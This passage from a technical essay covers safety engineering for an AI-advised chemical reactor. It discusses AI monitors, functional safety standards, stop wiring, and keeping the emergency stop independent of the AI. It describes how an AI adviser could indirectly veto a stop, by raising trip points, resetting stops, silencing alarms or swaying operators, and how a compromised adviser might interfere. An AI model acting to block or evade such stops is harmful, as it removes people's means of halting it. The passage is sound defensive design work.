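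Designers can also rely on a person too early, when they classify the risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a car feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that an AI perception system classifies as suitable. In the paper's analysis of malfunctions, switching on the feature by mistake got the lowest rating, with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Yet the mistake prompts drivers to let go of the wheel when they need to steer. A separate analysis, of hazards that arise without any fault in the hardware or software, rated the possible injuries as severe. A reactor supplier who argues that the adviser is harmless because an operator approves its settings makes the same assumption.

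### A fixed limit on a measured quantity

A fixed limit detects one thing, which engineers can specify exactly. The temperature trip responds in 26 seconds, with some variation as the valve ages, regardless of how busy the control room is or what the adviser recommends.

The quantity a trip measures matters more than the speed of its electronics. As the table shows, a trip on coolant flow closes the feed valve 100 seconds earlier than a trip on temperature, but it only detects a loss of coolant flow. If the adviser recommends too much feed, or a new raw material reacts faster than expected, the coolant flow stays normal while the mixture overheats. A temperature trip acts later but detects all three faults because it measures the overheating directly. The two trips complement each other, and either should be able to stop the feed alone.

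A limit can dangerously fail to trigger a stop when the hazard doesn't show up in the quantity it measures. The cold mixture full of unreacted material is the clearest example here, because its temperature stays well below the trip point until the reaction accelerates. A second limit that shuts off the feed whenever the mixture is too cold would prevent the worst of the build-up, but material can also accumulate at a normal temperature if, for example, the stirrer is mixing poorly.

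The limit can also become wrong while the instrument stays accurate. TR 5469 gives an example under *concept drift*, a change in which answer is right for the same inputs. A learned model uses distance measurements to judge whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If someone speeds up the machine, distances that used to be safe no longer are. A fixed distance limit would fail in the same way. On the reactor, an unchanged trip point gives less protection once the adviser raises the feed rate.

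Engineers can at least find these gaps on paper by asking, for each hazard, which limit detects it and how long before the harm. Any hazard for which they have no answer is a gap.

### An AI monitor

A learned monitor is attractive because it can combine many readings. It might detect that the mixture is giving off less heat than it should for the amount of feed, a sign that unreacted material is building up, even when no single reading is unusual. In a plant with cameras, it might detect a leak or a person in the wrong place. It could also monitor the adviser instead of the process, and request an adviser disconnect when the recommendations no longer make sense.

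TR 5469 distinguishes two ways to monitor an AI system such as the adviser. *Input monitoring* looks for situations unlike those in the training data, where the model's behaviour is untested. Simple limits on each input tend to miss these situations. For example, a coolant temperature of 28 °C and a high feed rate might each be common in the training data but never occur together. *Output monitoring* compares the recommendations with a known boundary or with another model. It can catch bad advice whatever the cause, even in a familiar situation.

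In a process with inertia, a limit on the present state triggers the stop too late. A feed rate can be acceptable at the current temperature and still take the reactor to a point from which cooling can't bring it back. The monitor therefore has to check that the plant could still reach a safe state after following the recommendation. For some systems, control theory offers a way to do this without AI. It uses a *barrier function*, a mathematical boundary around a set of states that the process can't leave as long as a simple controller takes over in time.

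If the monitor is itself a learned model, its designers have to show that it is independent enough of the model it checks. Two networks trained on the same plant records may both fail in a situation missing from those records.

A learned monitor usually computes its result quickly. The delay comes from how often it runs and how long it waits for confirmation. A monitor that runs once a minute and requires three alarming results in a row needs at least two minutes from the first of them, which is most of the reactor's 150 seconds.

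An AI monitor's failures are harder to deal with than its delays. Classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a threshold on the confidence score won't catch every error. Performance can also get worse without any fault, because the season changes or a technician replaces a sensor with a slightly different one. A fixed trip goes to the safe state if its wire breaks, but a learned monitor that can no longer detect a runaway keeps indicating normal operation.

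### Whether AI belongs in the safety function

Engineers disagree about whether a model like this should ever be part of the safety function, which people rely on to prevent the accident. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, describes how the burden of proof might shift in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. Kindermann expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. Some day they might have to explain why they hadn't used AI, if it would have prevented the accident. Some engineers say that day will never come, and others say it has already come for simpler applications.

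The main reason to let AI trigger the stop is that it may recognise hazards that conventional instruments can't. A thermometer, for example, can't distinguish a worker in front of a warehouse robot from a stack of boxes. If only a learned system would save the worker's life, excluding it from the safety function on principle is hard to defend.

That argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A robot can stop for an object without identifying it. A laser scanner and some geometry can establish that something is in the way, though the robot will then stop for boxes as well as people. AI is necessary only where the danger depends on what the object is, as on a press that has to accept workpieces but stop for hands. Even there, a fence or a light curtain may remove the need to tell them apart.

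The argument against letting AI trigger the stop is that its failure rate is uncertain. According to TR 5469, testing a learned system gives a statistical confidence interval for its error rate, not a hard upper bound. The interval holds only if the test data sufficiently resemble what the system will meet in use.

Showing that a monitor rarely misses a runaway takes many tests. If its chance of missing one is *p*, its chance of catching all of *n* independent test runaways is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.01, testers need enough runaways that a monitor with *p* = 0.01 would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. That takes 299 runaways without a miss. For *p* below 0.001, it takes about 3,000.

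No plant has 3,000 runaways to test with, so nearly all of them would come from a simulator. The tests would then measure how well the monitor handles simulated runaways. If the simulator leaves out fouling on the thermometer, or raw material from a new supplier, more simulated tests won't reveal the gap. Engineers also estimate the reliability of valves and relays from imperfect data, but they know how valves fail, and many plants have used the same model of valve for years.

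Carmakers face a similar problem with failures per hour. A new international project led by Chinese and American experts aims to set numerical targets for AI safety in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that automated driving may have at most one failure in 10,000 operating hours, and that the standard has to divide this figure among the AI subsystems. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running. If ten subsystems shared the allowance equally, each would need ten times as many failure-free hours. A fleet of cars can collect those hours in days, but a single reactor would need years, and the count starts again whenever somebody retrains the model.

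### What the standards allow

TR 5469 doesn't settle the dispute, but it offers a way to sort the cases. It classes AI technology by how well engineers can check it:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough. A simple linear formula with parameters that an engineer chose by hand would qualify.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover part of the problem, and additional methods can make up the rest.
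- **Class III:** no known methods are enough to reduce the risk sufficiently.

Deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. The document also distinguishes four usage levels, A to D, which are unrelated to the authority levels A0 to A2. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C it is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly. At level D it has no effect on the safety function, because it is kept separate and its behaviour is controlled.

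An AI monitor that can trip the reactor is at level A. The adviser is probably at level C, though it may look like level D. The document's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as an optimiser does when it runs the reactor close to its temperature limit.

At levels A to C, the classification allows only models that finish learning before they go into service, so an adviser that keeps learning in service would have to qualify for level D. For class III technology, the document lists no adequate set of methods even at level C. Read strictly, this means that a good trip may not be enough to make an opaque adviser acceptable. The owner would also have to limit the adviser's range tightly enough that its mistakes can't place demands on the trip beyond those it was designed for.

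One way around the problem is to use AI to find the rule but not to run it. Engineers can sometimes extract what a model has learned, check it and program it as ordinary software. Suppose a model trained on data from past batches shows that trouble follows whenever the coolant carries away much less heat than the feed should be producing. Engineers can confirm this with a heat balance and set a fixed limit on the difference between the two. The logic solver would then contain a formula that anyone can check, and the model would not need to run in the plant.

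TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, AI used to develop them, and conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. The reactor's trip is an example of the third. In June 2026 the specification was still a draft and its content might change, according to Reynolds & Moore's *iso iec ts 22440 inside the standard* (2026), an announcement for a webinar by a voting member of the committee. Comments on Part 3, which contains worked examples, had closed in April.

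The delay to TS 22440 matters because a more important standard, the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, refers to it. IEC 61508-1 is the general standard for functional safety. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), but the edition has not yet been published. Under the draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment, the standard applies on its own to class I software, but applies to class II software only together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. The scope doesn't include class III software. Until TS 22440 is final, a supplier who wants to put a class II monitor in a safety function has no settled requirements to meet.

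Buyers should look closely at a note in that draft that allows a *safety integrity level* (SIL), the reliability grade required of a safety function, for hardware running software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise an AI monitor as running on SIL-rated hardware. The rating would mean that the computer is unlikely to break down dangerously, but it would not cover whether the model recognises a runaway.

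### Letting AI request a stop but never veto one

A common compromise is to let the AI monitor trigger a stop but not block one. The reactor stops if any one of the temperature trip, the flow trip, the button or the monitor calls for it. If the monitor misses a runaway, the other triggers work as they would have without it. Nobody has to prove the monitor's miss rate, because the safety calculation assumes no risk reduction from the monitor.

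If the temperature trip fails in one demand out of 100, the monitor misses one runaway in ten, and the two fail independently, both fail in only one demand out of 1,000. Much of this tenfold improvement disappears if the two share a thermometer.

The drawback is false stops. Suppose the monitor checks the reactor once a minute and wrongly detects a runaway in one check out of 100,000, which would be a very good result for a classifier. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it would stop the reactor falsely about five times a year. If a real runaway begins once in ten years and the monitor catches 90% of them, only about one in 59 of its stops would be for a real runaway. To get down to one false stop in ten years, it could make only one such error in about five million checks.

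These stops create safety risks as well as losing batches, because shutting down and restarting are hazardous and people tired of false alarms tend to disable whatever causes them. For example, before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber had built a delay into the car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

The rule is less disruptive if the monitor requests a milder response than a full stop. It could request that the adviser be disconnected, or cut the feed to a low rate that engineers have already shown to be safe, and leave the full stop to the fixed limits and the operator. A plant manager may tolerate five needless disconnects a year but have the monitor removed after five needless shutdowns. The milder response has to be safe from every state in which the monitor might request it, which rules out extra cooling for a cold mixture.

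The ban on vetoes also has to cover indirect vetoes. An AI can in practice veto a stop if it can raise the trip point, reset a stop or silence an alarm. It can also do so by declaring a thermometer faulty, if the logic solver then ignores that thermometer. A diagnostic model can still be useful for detecting faulty sensors, as long as a suspected fault leads to a stop or a repair and never leaves the system with one less trigger.

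The hardest kind of veto to exclude is the AI monitor's influence on whether the operator presses the stop button. In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students missed far more events when an aid that usually alerted them stayed silent. Similarly, a green light labelled "no runaway detected" gives an operator with doubts a reason not to press the button. It is safer to show the monitor's result only when it calls for action. Operators will still learn to expect a warning, however, so the monitor and the operator should not be counted as independent safeguards.

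The rule also assumes that stopping is safe, which is usually true for the reactor. But a car that brakes hard on a motorway because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle endangers the people behind it, so the pressure to let AI cancel a stop is much greater for cars.

### When AI is allowed to hold back a stop

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting AI do this under strict conditions. The design builds on Perception Simplex, an older one for automated cars, in which a learned system drives the car. A simpler safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm, and brakes to a full stop if the learned system has missed one.

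The safety layer is mathematically guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be for detection to be guaranteed. This limits the car to speeds at which it can stop within the distance where detection is guaranteed.

The older design can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for parked cars beside the road. Synergistic Simplex takes the lane markings from the learned system. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther to the side. An AI output can therefore cancel an emergency stop, which safety standards normally prohibit.

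The safety layer guards against failures of the learned obstacle detector, and whether it may use another learned output depends on how errors spread between functions. It may use an output that is *independent* of the detector, meaning that neither feeds into the other, as with lane detection. It may not use an output *upstream* of the detector, such as that of a shared step that cleans up the sensor data, because one error there could make both the detector and the safety layer fail. Bansal and colleagues prove that, with an independent output, a failure of the obstacle detector alone can't cause a collision, provided the safety layer's other assumptions hold.

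The proof doesn't cover a failure of both lane detection and obstacle detection, but the paper does compare the risks in that case. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane error causes an accident by itself, *f*₂ the chance that an unguarded missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of an accident is then:

- *f*₁ with the older design
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex
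- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no safety layer

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 20%, 56% and 92%. In this example, letting the AI hold back a stop removes half of the protection the older design offered.

How much this matters depends on how often both fail together, and the definition of independence doesn't rule out a shared cause of failure. Two functions count as independent if neither feeds the other, even if both use the same camera. Low sun or dirt on the lens could make both fail at once. The experiments don't measure this risk because the paper assumes that the sensors work and that lane detection is correct in the situations it tests.

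In those experiments, Bansal and colleagues used a driving simulator and made the learned system blind to a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each situation. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while both guarded designs stopped every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, no run ended in a crash, but the older design finished the route in only one of its ten runs, while Synergistic Simplex finished it in seven.

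The gain in usefulness is clear. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since a design that crashed in a quarter of such situations would still have about a 6% chance of the same result. The case for safety rests on the proof and its assumptions. One assumption is that obstacles don't move towards the car, so the proof doesn't cover pedestrians or crossing traffic.

An AI veto would be much less useful on the reactor. It might save a batch when the temperature rises for a harmless reason, such as a planned step in the recipe. But the model would probably use the same temperature readings and heat estimates as the adviser, so one wrong reading could lead the adviser to recommend too much feed and the model to cancel the trip. If one recipe needs a higher limit, engineers can calculate it in advance and give operators a locked selector switch.

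Information can more safely flow from the safety system to the AI adviser. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer also sends the learned system the limit it has violated and lets it try again before overriding it. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the car's lane, this let the car change lanes in time and finish the route in 29 of 39 runs. The reactor's safety system could likewise send its trip point and current readings to the adviser, which would recalculate any feed rate that would bring the temperature too close to the trip point. If the adviser did not use this information, the trip would still shut off the feed at the same temperature.

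## Wiring the stop from trigger to actuator

A stop command travels from the emergency button through a pair of contacts and a safety relay to a small electric valve, which controls the air that holds the reactor's feed valve open. The wiring determines whether a fault along this path shuts the reactor down at once or stays hidden until somebody needs the stop.

### From the button to the feed valve

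An emergency button stays down once pressed. Two *normally closed* contacts behind it conduct electricity until the button pushes them apart. Each contact has its own circuit, or *channel*, so if one contact sticks, the other still breaks its circuit.

Both channels lead to a *safety relay*, the simplest kind of logic solver. In an ordinary relay, current in a coil holds a pair of contacts together, and a spring separates them when the current stops. After many operations the contacts can weld together, and the relay then stays on even when the current stops. A safety relay contains two relays with their output contacts in series, so the output loses power if either relay opens. Each relay also has a monitoring contact, mechanically linked to the output contact so that it can't close while the output contact is welded. If a monitoring contact fails to close after a stop, the safety relay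 blocks the next start. Plants with many triggers instead use a *safety controller*, a computer built for this job.

The safety relay also runs a *discrepancy check* on the two channels, which should open within a fraction of a second of each other. If only one opens, the reactor still stops, but the relay won't reset until someone repairs the fault. Without this check, the button would keep working with one good contact, and nobody would find out about the fault until the second contact failed too.

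A crushed cable can defeat both channels by pressing their wires against a live one, so that current still reaches the relay when the contacts open. Safety devices can detect such faults with test pulses, which are interruptions too short to release the relay. If a device pulses each channel at a different time, a pulse from one that appears on the other shows that their wires are touching. Control Design's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety* (2025) describes test pulses as a continuous check that the device will work when needed. This slightly overstates what they check, because a pulse tests the wiring but can't show that a corroded button will move.

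At the actuator end, the relay's output powers a solenoid valve in the feed valve's air line. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* describes the usual arrangement. While current flows, the solenoid lets compressed air hold the feed valve open. When the current stops, the air escapes and a spring closes the feed valve.

This last device deserves the most attention because actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip, according to HSE, the British safety regulator. HSE also warns against assuming that a control valve, which normally adjusts a flow, can shut that flow off completely. The reactor's feed valve both adjusts the flow and shuts it off, so its specification needs a limit on leakage when closed. The alternative is a second valve in the same pipe, used only to shut off the feed.

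### Why the circuit carries current in normal running

The button's fail-safe circuit stops the reactor whenever it loses current, a design engineers call *de-energise to trip*. An *energise-to-trip* circuit carries current only when the stop is triggered, so a cut wire has no effect until an emergency, when it prevents the stop from working.

According to handbook figures quoted in Foord and Howard's presentation *Energise to trip?*, about 90% of relay failures leave the circuit open, because the contacts don't close or the coil has failed. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, about nine in ten relay failures therefore cause a needless stop, and the rest could prevent a necessary one. In an energise-to-trip circuit, the proportions are reversed.

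Most valve failures don't depend on how the circuit is wired. In the same figures, 60% are leaks through a closed valve and 20% are valves that stick. Both are dangerous in the feed valve, but if a coolant valve has to open, a leak while it is closed doesn't interfere with the stop.

Sensors need similar care. Industrial sensors commonly send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). If 4 mA stands for 0 °C and 20 mA for 200 °C, a broken wire gives 0 mA, which corresponds to −50 °C. A logic solver that only checks for high temperatures would treat this as a very cold reactor and leave the feed open. The solver should therefore also trip on any current well below 4 mA. Foord and Howard mention an alternative, a reverse-acting sensor whose current falls as the temperature rises, so that a dead sensor gives a high temperature reading. This needs no extra check, but technicians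 have to remember that the signal is reversed.

De-energise to trip is the wrong choice when the safe state needs energy, as it does for the coolant pump. The choice is less obvious for a valve that releases a chemical inhibitor to stop a runaway reaction. If the valve opens on loss of power, every brief power cut ruins a batch, but if it needs power to open, it cannot open when the power fails during a runaway.

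The international standard for process plants, IEC 61511, allows energise-to-trip circuits on certain conditions. According to the consultancy Kenexis, the circuits need an alarm for loss of power and a way to detect a broken circuit. Since the 2016 edition, a backup supply has been recommended rather than strictly required. An owner would be unwise to omit it for a pump that prevents a runaway.

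Foord and Howard (2007), in *Energise or De-Energise to Trip?*, note that backup supplies and fault detection have improved greatly since de-energise to trip became customary. They conclude that energise to trip can work, but that there are more ways to get it wrong. That seems to justify using energise to trip for the coolant pump, but not giving up the spring on the feed valve.

A spring-operated shutdown valve can still fail open, as one did on an offshore pipeline in 2010. HSE's *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* (2010) reports that corrosion had apparently broken the rods holding the spring in place, and the spring flew off. An electrical check of the stop circuit would not have revealed the corrosion.

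### Where the adviser's commands enter

The adviser's recommendation takes a separate route. After an operator approves a feed rate, it goes through a *range limit*, which sets the highest and lowest permitted values, and a *rate limit*, which sets how fast the value may change. The ordinary controller uses the result as its setpoint and adjusts the feed valve to match it.

Suppose the feed is running at 60% of its maximum and the adviser recommends 95%. A range limit cuts the request to 80%, and a rate limit of 2 percentage points a minute spreads the increase over 10 minutes, which gives the operator time to notice an unwelcome trend. The rate limit should apply only to increases, or it would also slow a sensible reduction.

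These limits belong in the controller, where the adviser can't change them. Under HSE's guidance, control systems should prevent or verify operator commands that might place a demand on the protective system. The guidance was written with people in mind, but the reasoning applies equally to an adviser. Separate limits can miss bad combinations, so the highest permitted feed should also depend on the measured coolant flow.

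The stop cuts the air supply between the controller and the valve. The controller may keep signalling for 80% feed, but without air the valve closes. No command from the adviser can override the stop, because every command needs the air supply to have any effect.

A common design fault is a stop button that sends a message to the same software that carries the advice. On a control-room screen, it may look identical to a stop button wired separately from that software.

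| | Stop cuts the valve's air supply | Stop is a message to the control software |
|---|---|---|
| Route of the advice | Adviser → limits → controller → feed valve | Adviser → limits → controller → feed valve |
| Route of the stop | Button → safety relay → solenoid → air escapes → spring closes feed valve | Button → network → controller software → "feed 0%" → feed valve |
| The software freezes | The valve closes | The valve stays where it was |
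| The adviser sends a new feed rate after the stop | Nothing happens, because the valve has no air | The feed may resume |
| Someone cuts the stop cable | The valve closes | Nothing happens, and the button is dead |

The fourth row is the most specific to AI. An adviser working at A2, without approval, might send a feed rate every 10 seconds. If the software obeys the latest command, a stop lasts 10 seconds at most. A programmer can give the stop priority, but then the stop depends on that program and every later update to it working correctly.

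A subtler version of the mistake occurs in modern motor control cabinets, where a trip may travel as a digital message to a programmable device. HSE advises caution because such devices can fail in ways that are hard to predict. It says it is normally practicable to have the trip signal act directly on the final contactor, the heavy-duty switch that supplies the motor.

The solenoid stops the feed, but the controller should still receive a copy of the stop signal so that it can drop to zero feed too. Many controllers add up the difference between setpoint and measurement over time. With the valve shut and the setpoint at 80%, that total keeps growing and drives the controller's output towards fully open. If nobody clears the total, the valve opens wide when its air returns.

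### Taking the energy away from a motor

*Safe torque off* is the motor equivalent of venting the air. *Sichere Antriebssteuerungen mit Frequenzumrichtern* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2018), a guide to safe motor drives, describes it for frequency inverters, which control a motor's speed. An inverter creates a rotating magnetic field by switching power transistors on and off in a rapid pattern. Safe torque off can block the pulses that trigger the transistors. The motor then produces no turning force, even if the controller is still commanding full speed.

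The guide's publisher, the German accident insurance association DGUV, also lists other ways to achieve safe torque off, including contactors on either side of the inverter, the inverter's enable signal and its speed setpoint. The function's reliability depends on how these are combined. On an AI-advised machine, the setpoint is the weakest of them because the AI's advice reaches the inverter by the same path.

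Safe torque off stops the motor from producing torque but doesn't brake it. A heavy rotor coasts, and a load on a vertical axis can fall unless a mechanical brake holds it. Safe torque off also doesn't isolate the motor electrically, so an electrician who relied on it could still get a shock.

If coasting takes too long, the drive can brake the motor first and then apply safe torque off. A timer is the cheaper way to delay the cutoff, but DGUV warns that nothing checks the braking while it runs, so a faulty drive could keep the motor running or even speed it up. A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second with a one-second timer could travel 2 metres before the power went off. A monitored stop compares the actual slowdown with the intended one and cuts the power as soon as they diverge. DGUV considers this essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tonnes and could break loose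 if the drive sped up while the drum was unbalanced.

### Latching and reset

Twisting the emergency stop button to release it closes its contacts again, but the safety relay should stay off until somebody presses a separate reset button. The relay should respond only to the reset button changing from unpressed to pressed. Otherwise, a jammed or taped-down reset button would restart the equipment whenever the emergency stop button was released.

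Even with a correct relay, the control software can still restart the machine unsafely. Jeremy Pollard, writing for Control Design, describes an underground drilling machine whose hydraulic motor came on by itself after an emergency stop. A hose whipped and struck the operator, who wasn't supposed to be there while the pump was on. The contractor had latched the motor's run command, meaning it stayed on until something cancelled it, and the emergency stop had cut the power without cancelling the command. The program needed to latch the stop instead.

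The same thing can happen after an ordinary power cut. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also prohibits machines from starting unexpectedly when they lose or regain power or a network connection.

### What a heartbeat proves

The software in a stop path can freeze, so designers add a *watchdog timer*. If the program doesn't restart the timer at regular intervals, the timer runs out and resets the processor or switches off its outputs. Similarly, with a *heartbeat*, one computer sends a regular signal to another, which acts if the signal stops.

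Both prove only that some part of a program is running. Suppose the reactor's adviser sends a heartbeat every second from a small, separate routine, while the part that reads the thermometers has been stuck since noon. The heartbeat continues normally, but the advice is based on noon's temperatures. The heartbeat would also continue normally if the adviser had up-to-date readings but recommended far too much feed.

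Designers can make the signal more informative. The program should restart the watchdog only at the end of a complete cycle, after reading the inputs and writing the outputs. The adviser's heartbeat can include the time of its latest temperature reading so that the controller can reject advice based on old data, but neither measure tests whether the advice is good.

The response also has to suit the program that failed. If the adviser goes silent, the plant needs to disconnect it but can usually keep running. If the logic solver goes silent, the reactor no longer has a working trip, so the outputs should lose power and the reactor should stop.

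### Remote and wireless stops

A handheld radio stop can work like an energised wire if the robot or reactor may run only while it keeps receiving a "run permitted" message. The machine then stops when someone presses the button, and also when a flat battery, interference or a broken transmitter cuts off the messages. In a design that sends a message only when someone presses the button, any of those faults can block the stop. In Negri's warehouse analysis, the sender repeats a lost stop command up to three times, which helps with brief interference but not with a broken transmitter.

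Each message also needs a counter or a time stamp. Without one, a faulty radio that keeps repeating an old message would keep the machine running.

The designer then has to choose how long a silence to tolerate. Suppose the handheld sends 10 messages a second and each has a 1% chance of getting lost. If the robot stops after three missing messages in a row, it will make nearly one false stop a day. If it waits for five, false stops fall to about one in 30 years. But at full speed the robot travels about 60 cm before it starts to brake if it waits for three missing messages, and about a metre if it waits for five. These false-stop rates hold only if losses are independent. In a warehouse, a steel shelf can block many messages in a row, so only measurements on site will give a realistic rate.

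The Machinery Regulation requires that a failed or faulty wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. It doesn't set a maximum delay or specify which type of stop must follow, so the risk assessment has to determine both. For the robot, a controlled stop followed by removal of power is usually sensible, with an immediate power cut if the braking fails.

Half a second hardly matters for the reactor, because the valve needs 15 seconds. But an operator with a handheld stop might lose the signal several times a shift by walking behind a steel tank. If wired buttons and the automatic trips still protect the reactor, an alarm may be a better response to a lost signal than a shutdown. The handheld must then show clearly that it isn't working, because somebody may reach for it in an emergency.

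A stop button in a distant control room raises the same questions, and it adds the whole network between the two sites to the stop path. The button can supplement the trips on the reactor but shouldn't replace any of them.

### A stop on two kinds of processor

In *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology supported by Volvo Group, Wen and Tan (2026) built an emergency stop for autonomous vehicles in places such as ports and mines, with both channels on a single chip. Using a powerful chip is attractive because it can also do other work, but the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1 then requires evidence that this work can't block or delay the stop.

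Channel A runs on a fixed Cortex-R5 core in the chip, and channel B runs on a MicroBlaze, a processor the designers configured in the same chip's programmable circuitry. The channels have separate memories and differently written programs, so one design error is less likely to disable both.

Each channel independently reads the button's contacts and decides whether to stop. Every 5 milliseconds (ms), it sends the other channel a short message containing its status, a counter, a changing pattern and a checksum. A channel enters an error state if, for 30 ms, it receives no valid messages or disagrees with the other channel. Each channel also compares two copies of its safety data every millisecond, checks its program for corruption and tests its processor. A watchdog restarts a channel that has hung for 50 ms.

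Channel A has a hardware watchdog. Channel B's watchdog is software running on the processor it checks, so a fault that blocks the processor's timer signals would also disable the watchdog. Wen and Tan say that a product would need an independent watchdog.

In Wen and Tan's tests, pressing the button put both channels into the stop state, where they stayed until somebody released the button and pressed a separate reset. When one input of a channel was unplugged, the other channel detected the disagreement and entered its error state. It did the same when Wen and Tan injected internal faults by command. Those commands set a fault flag or altered a checksum result, so they show that the system reacts to a detected fault, but not that the self-tests would find a damaged processor or memory.

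Wen and Tan did not measure the time from pressing the button to the stop. The figures of 1, 5, 30 and 50 ms are design settings. They report that one channel detected the other's fault within one monitoring cycle, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that waits 30 ms. A vehicle designer would have to measure the whole path, including the brakes. None of the reported tests ran other work on the chip, so the delay on a shared chip remains unknown.

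The outputs only light lamps, and their coding would be a trap for anyone who connected them to a real vehicle. Each channel has a trip signal, which is 1 when it requests a stop, and a health signal, which is 1 when it is working:

| State | Trip signal | Health signal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 0 | 0 |
| Running | 0 | 1 |
| Emergency stop | 1 | 1 |
| Internal error | 0 | 0 |

The output stage should permit movement only while both health signals indicate a healthy channel and both trip signals are 0. A broken wire on a health signal would then also stop the vehicle. The trip signals are not enough on their own because a channel's trip signal is 0 during an internal error, just as in normal running. If the brakes acted only when either trip signal became 1, a fault in channel A would put A into the error state, and channel B would follow when it detected the disagreement. Both trip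 signals would then be 0, so the vehicle could keep moving and the button would have no effect until someone reset the system.

Wen and Tan rate the design at performance level d, the second-highest of five grades in ISO 13849-1. The rating requires at least 65 points for measures against common-cause failure, and they give the design 80. But 25 of those points are for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they assume for a finished product and did not test on the prototype. Without those points, the design scores 55, which is too low for the rating. The thesis makes a good case for having two different processors check each other, but nobody could rely on its stop yet.

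### Wiring the reactor

Each device in the reactor's stop path must respond correctly both when the temperature trip acts and when the plant loses power. The electronics don't need to respond within milliseconds, because the reactor's valve takes 15 seconds to close.

| Device | Normal running | Temperature trip | Loss of the main power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed valve | Solenoid on; the controller sets the opening | Solenoid off; spring closes the valve | Spring closes the valve |
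| Feed pump | Running | Safe torque off; the pump coasts to a halt | Stops |
| Coolant valve | Solenoid on; the controller sets the opening | Solenoid off; spring opens the valve fully | Spring opens the valve fully |
| Coolant pump | Running | Keeps its supply; a standby pump starts if the flow is low | Restarts on a backup supply |
| Stirrer | Running | Keeps its supply | Restarts on the backup supply if the stop was brief enough for safe mixing |

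The coolant pump and stirrer must be on a separate circuit from the one the emergency button cuts. If an electrician tidied the cabinet by putting every motor behind one contactor, pressing the button would stop the cooling and stirring and could cause a runaway reaction.

Starting the standby pump is an energise-to-trip action, so it needs an alarm for loss of supply, continuous monitoring of the start circuit and a backup supply tested under load. The start signal should come from the coolant flow. HSE recommends measuring flow rather than whether the pump has stopped, because a pump can run without moving any water. For the stirrer, it recommends measuring torque, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns.

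The backup supply also has a deadline. If a generator takes 60 seconds to restore the coolant after a power cut, it meets the assumed limit of 200 seconds with 140 seconds to spare. At the highest feed rate, the process runs twice as fast, so the limit falls to 100 seconds and the margin to 40.

The logic solver needs separate outputs for the coolant and feed valves so that the low-temperature trip can shut off the feed without starting full cooling. The emergency button should also shut off the feed and leave the coolant under normal control, because nobody can know in advance why someone will press it. If the mixture is overheating, the high-temperature trip will open the coolant valve anyway.

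In a power cut, the spring opens the coolant valve whether the mixture is hot or cold. The designers choose full cooling because overheating leaves less time to act than overcooling does. Operators should therefore assume after a power cut that the vessel may hold cold, unreacted material, and check before they restart the stirrer or the feed.

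## Keeping the stop path independent of the AI

The reactor's stop now has its own wires, but the AI adviser could still interfere with it through something they share, such as a computer, a network or a password. Designers need a testable requirement that no output, failure, delay, update or compromise of the AI may prevent the stop, slow it beyond its time budget or reset it.

An *output* here means a bad recommendation from an adviser that otherwise works. *Updates* are on the list because a new version may need more memory or network capacity than the old one, even if its advice is better. *Compromise* means an attacker has taken control of the adviser and can use all its permissions. Five causes and three effects make 15 questions to ask about anything the AI and the stop share. For example, could an update slow the stop, or could a compromised adviser reset it? The time budget has to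 be based on the highest feed rate the adviser may recommend, because that leaves the least time. On the reactor, the margin is then 49 seconds.

This requirement doesn't cover a fault in a thermometer that the adviser shares with the automatic trip. If the thermometer reads too low, it misleads the adviser and keeps the trip from firing when it should, even though the adviser hasn't failed or interfered with the stop. A further rule is therefore needed that no single fault may both push the reactor towards danger and disable the stop.

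Both rules still allow the AI to read the safety system's data and request a stop.

### What the AI and the stop might share

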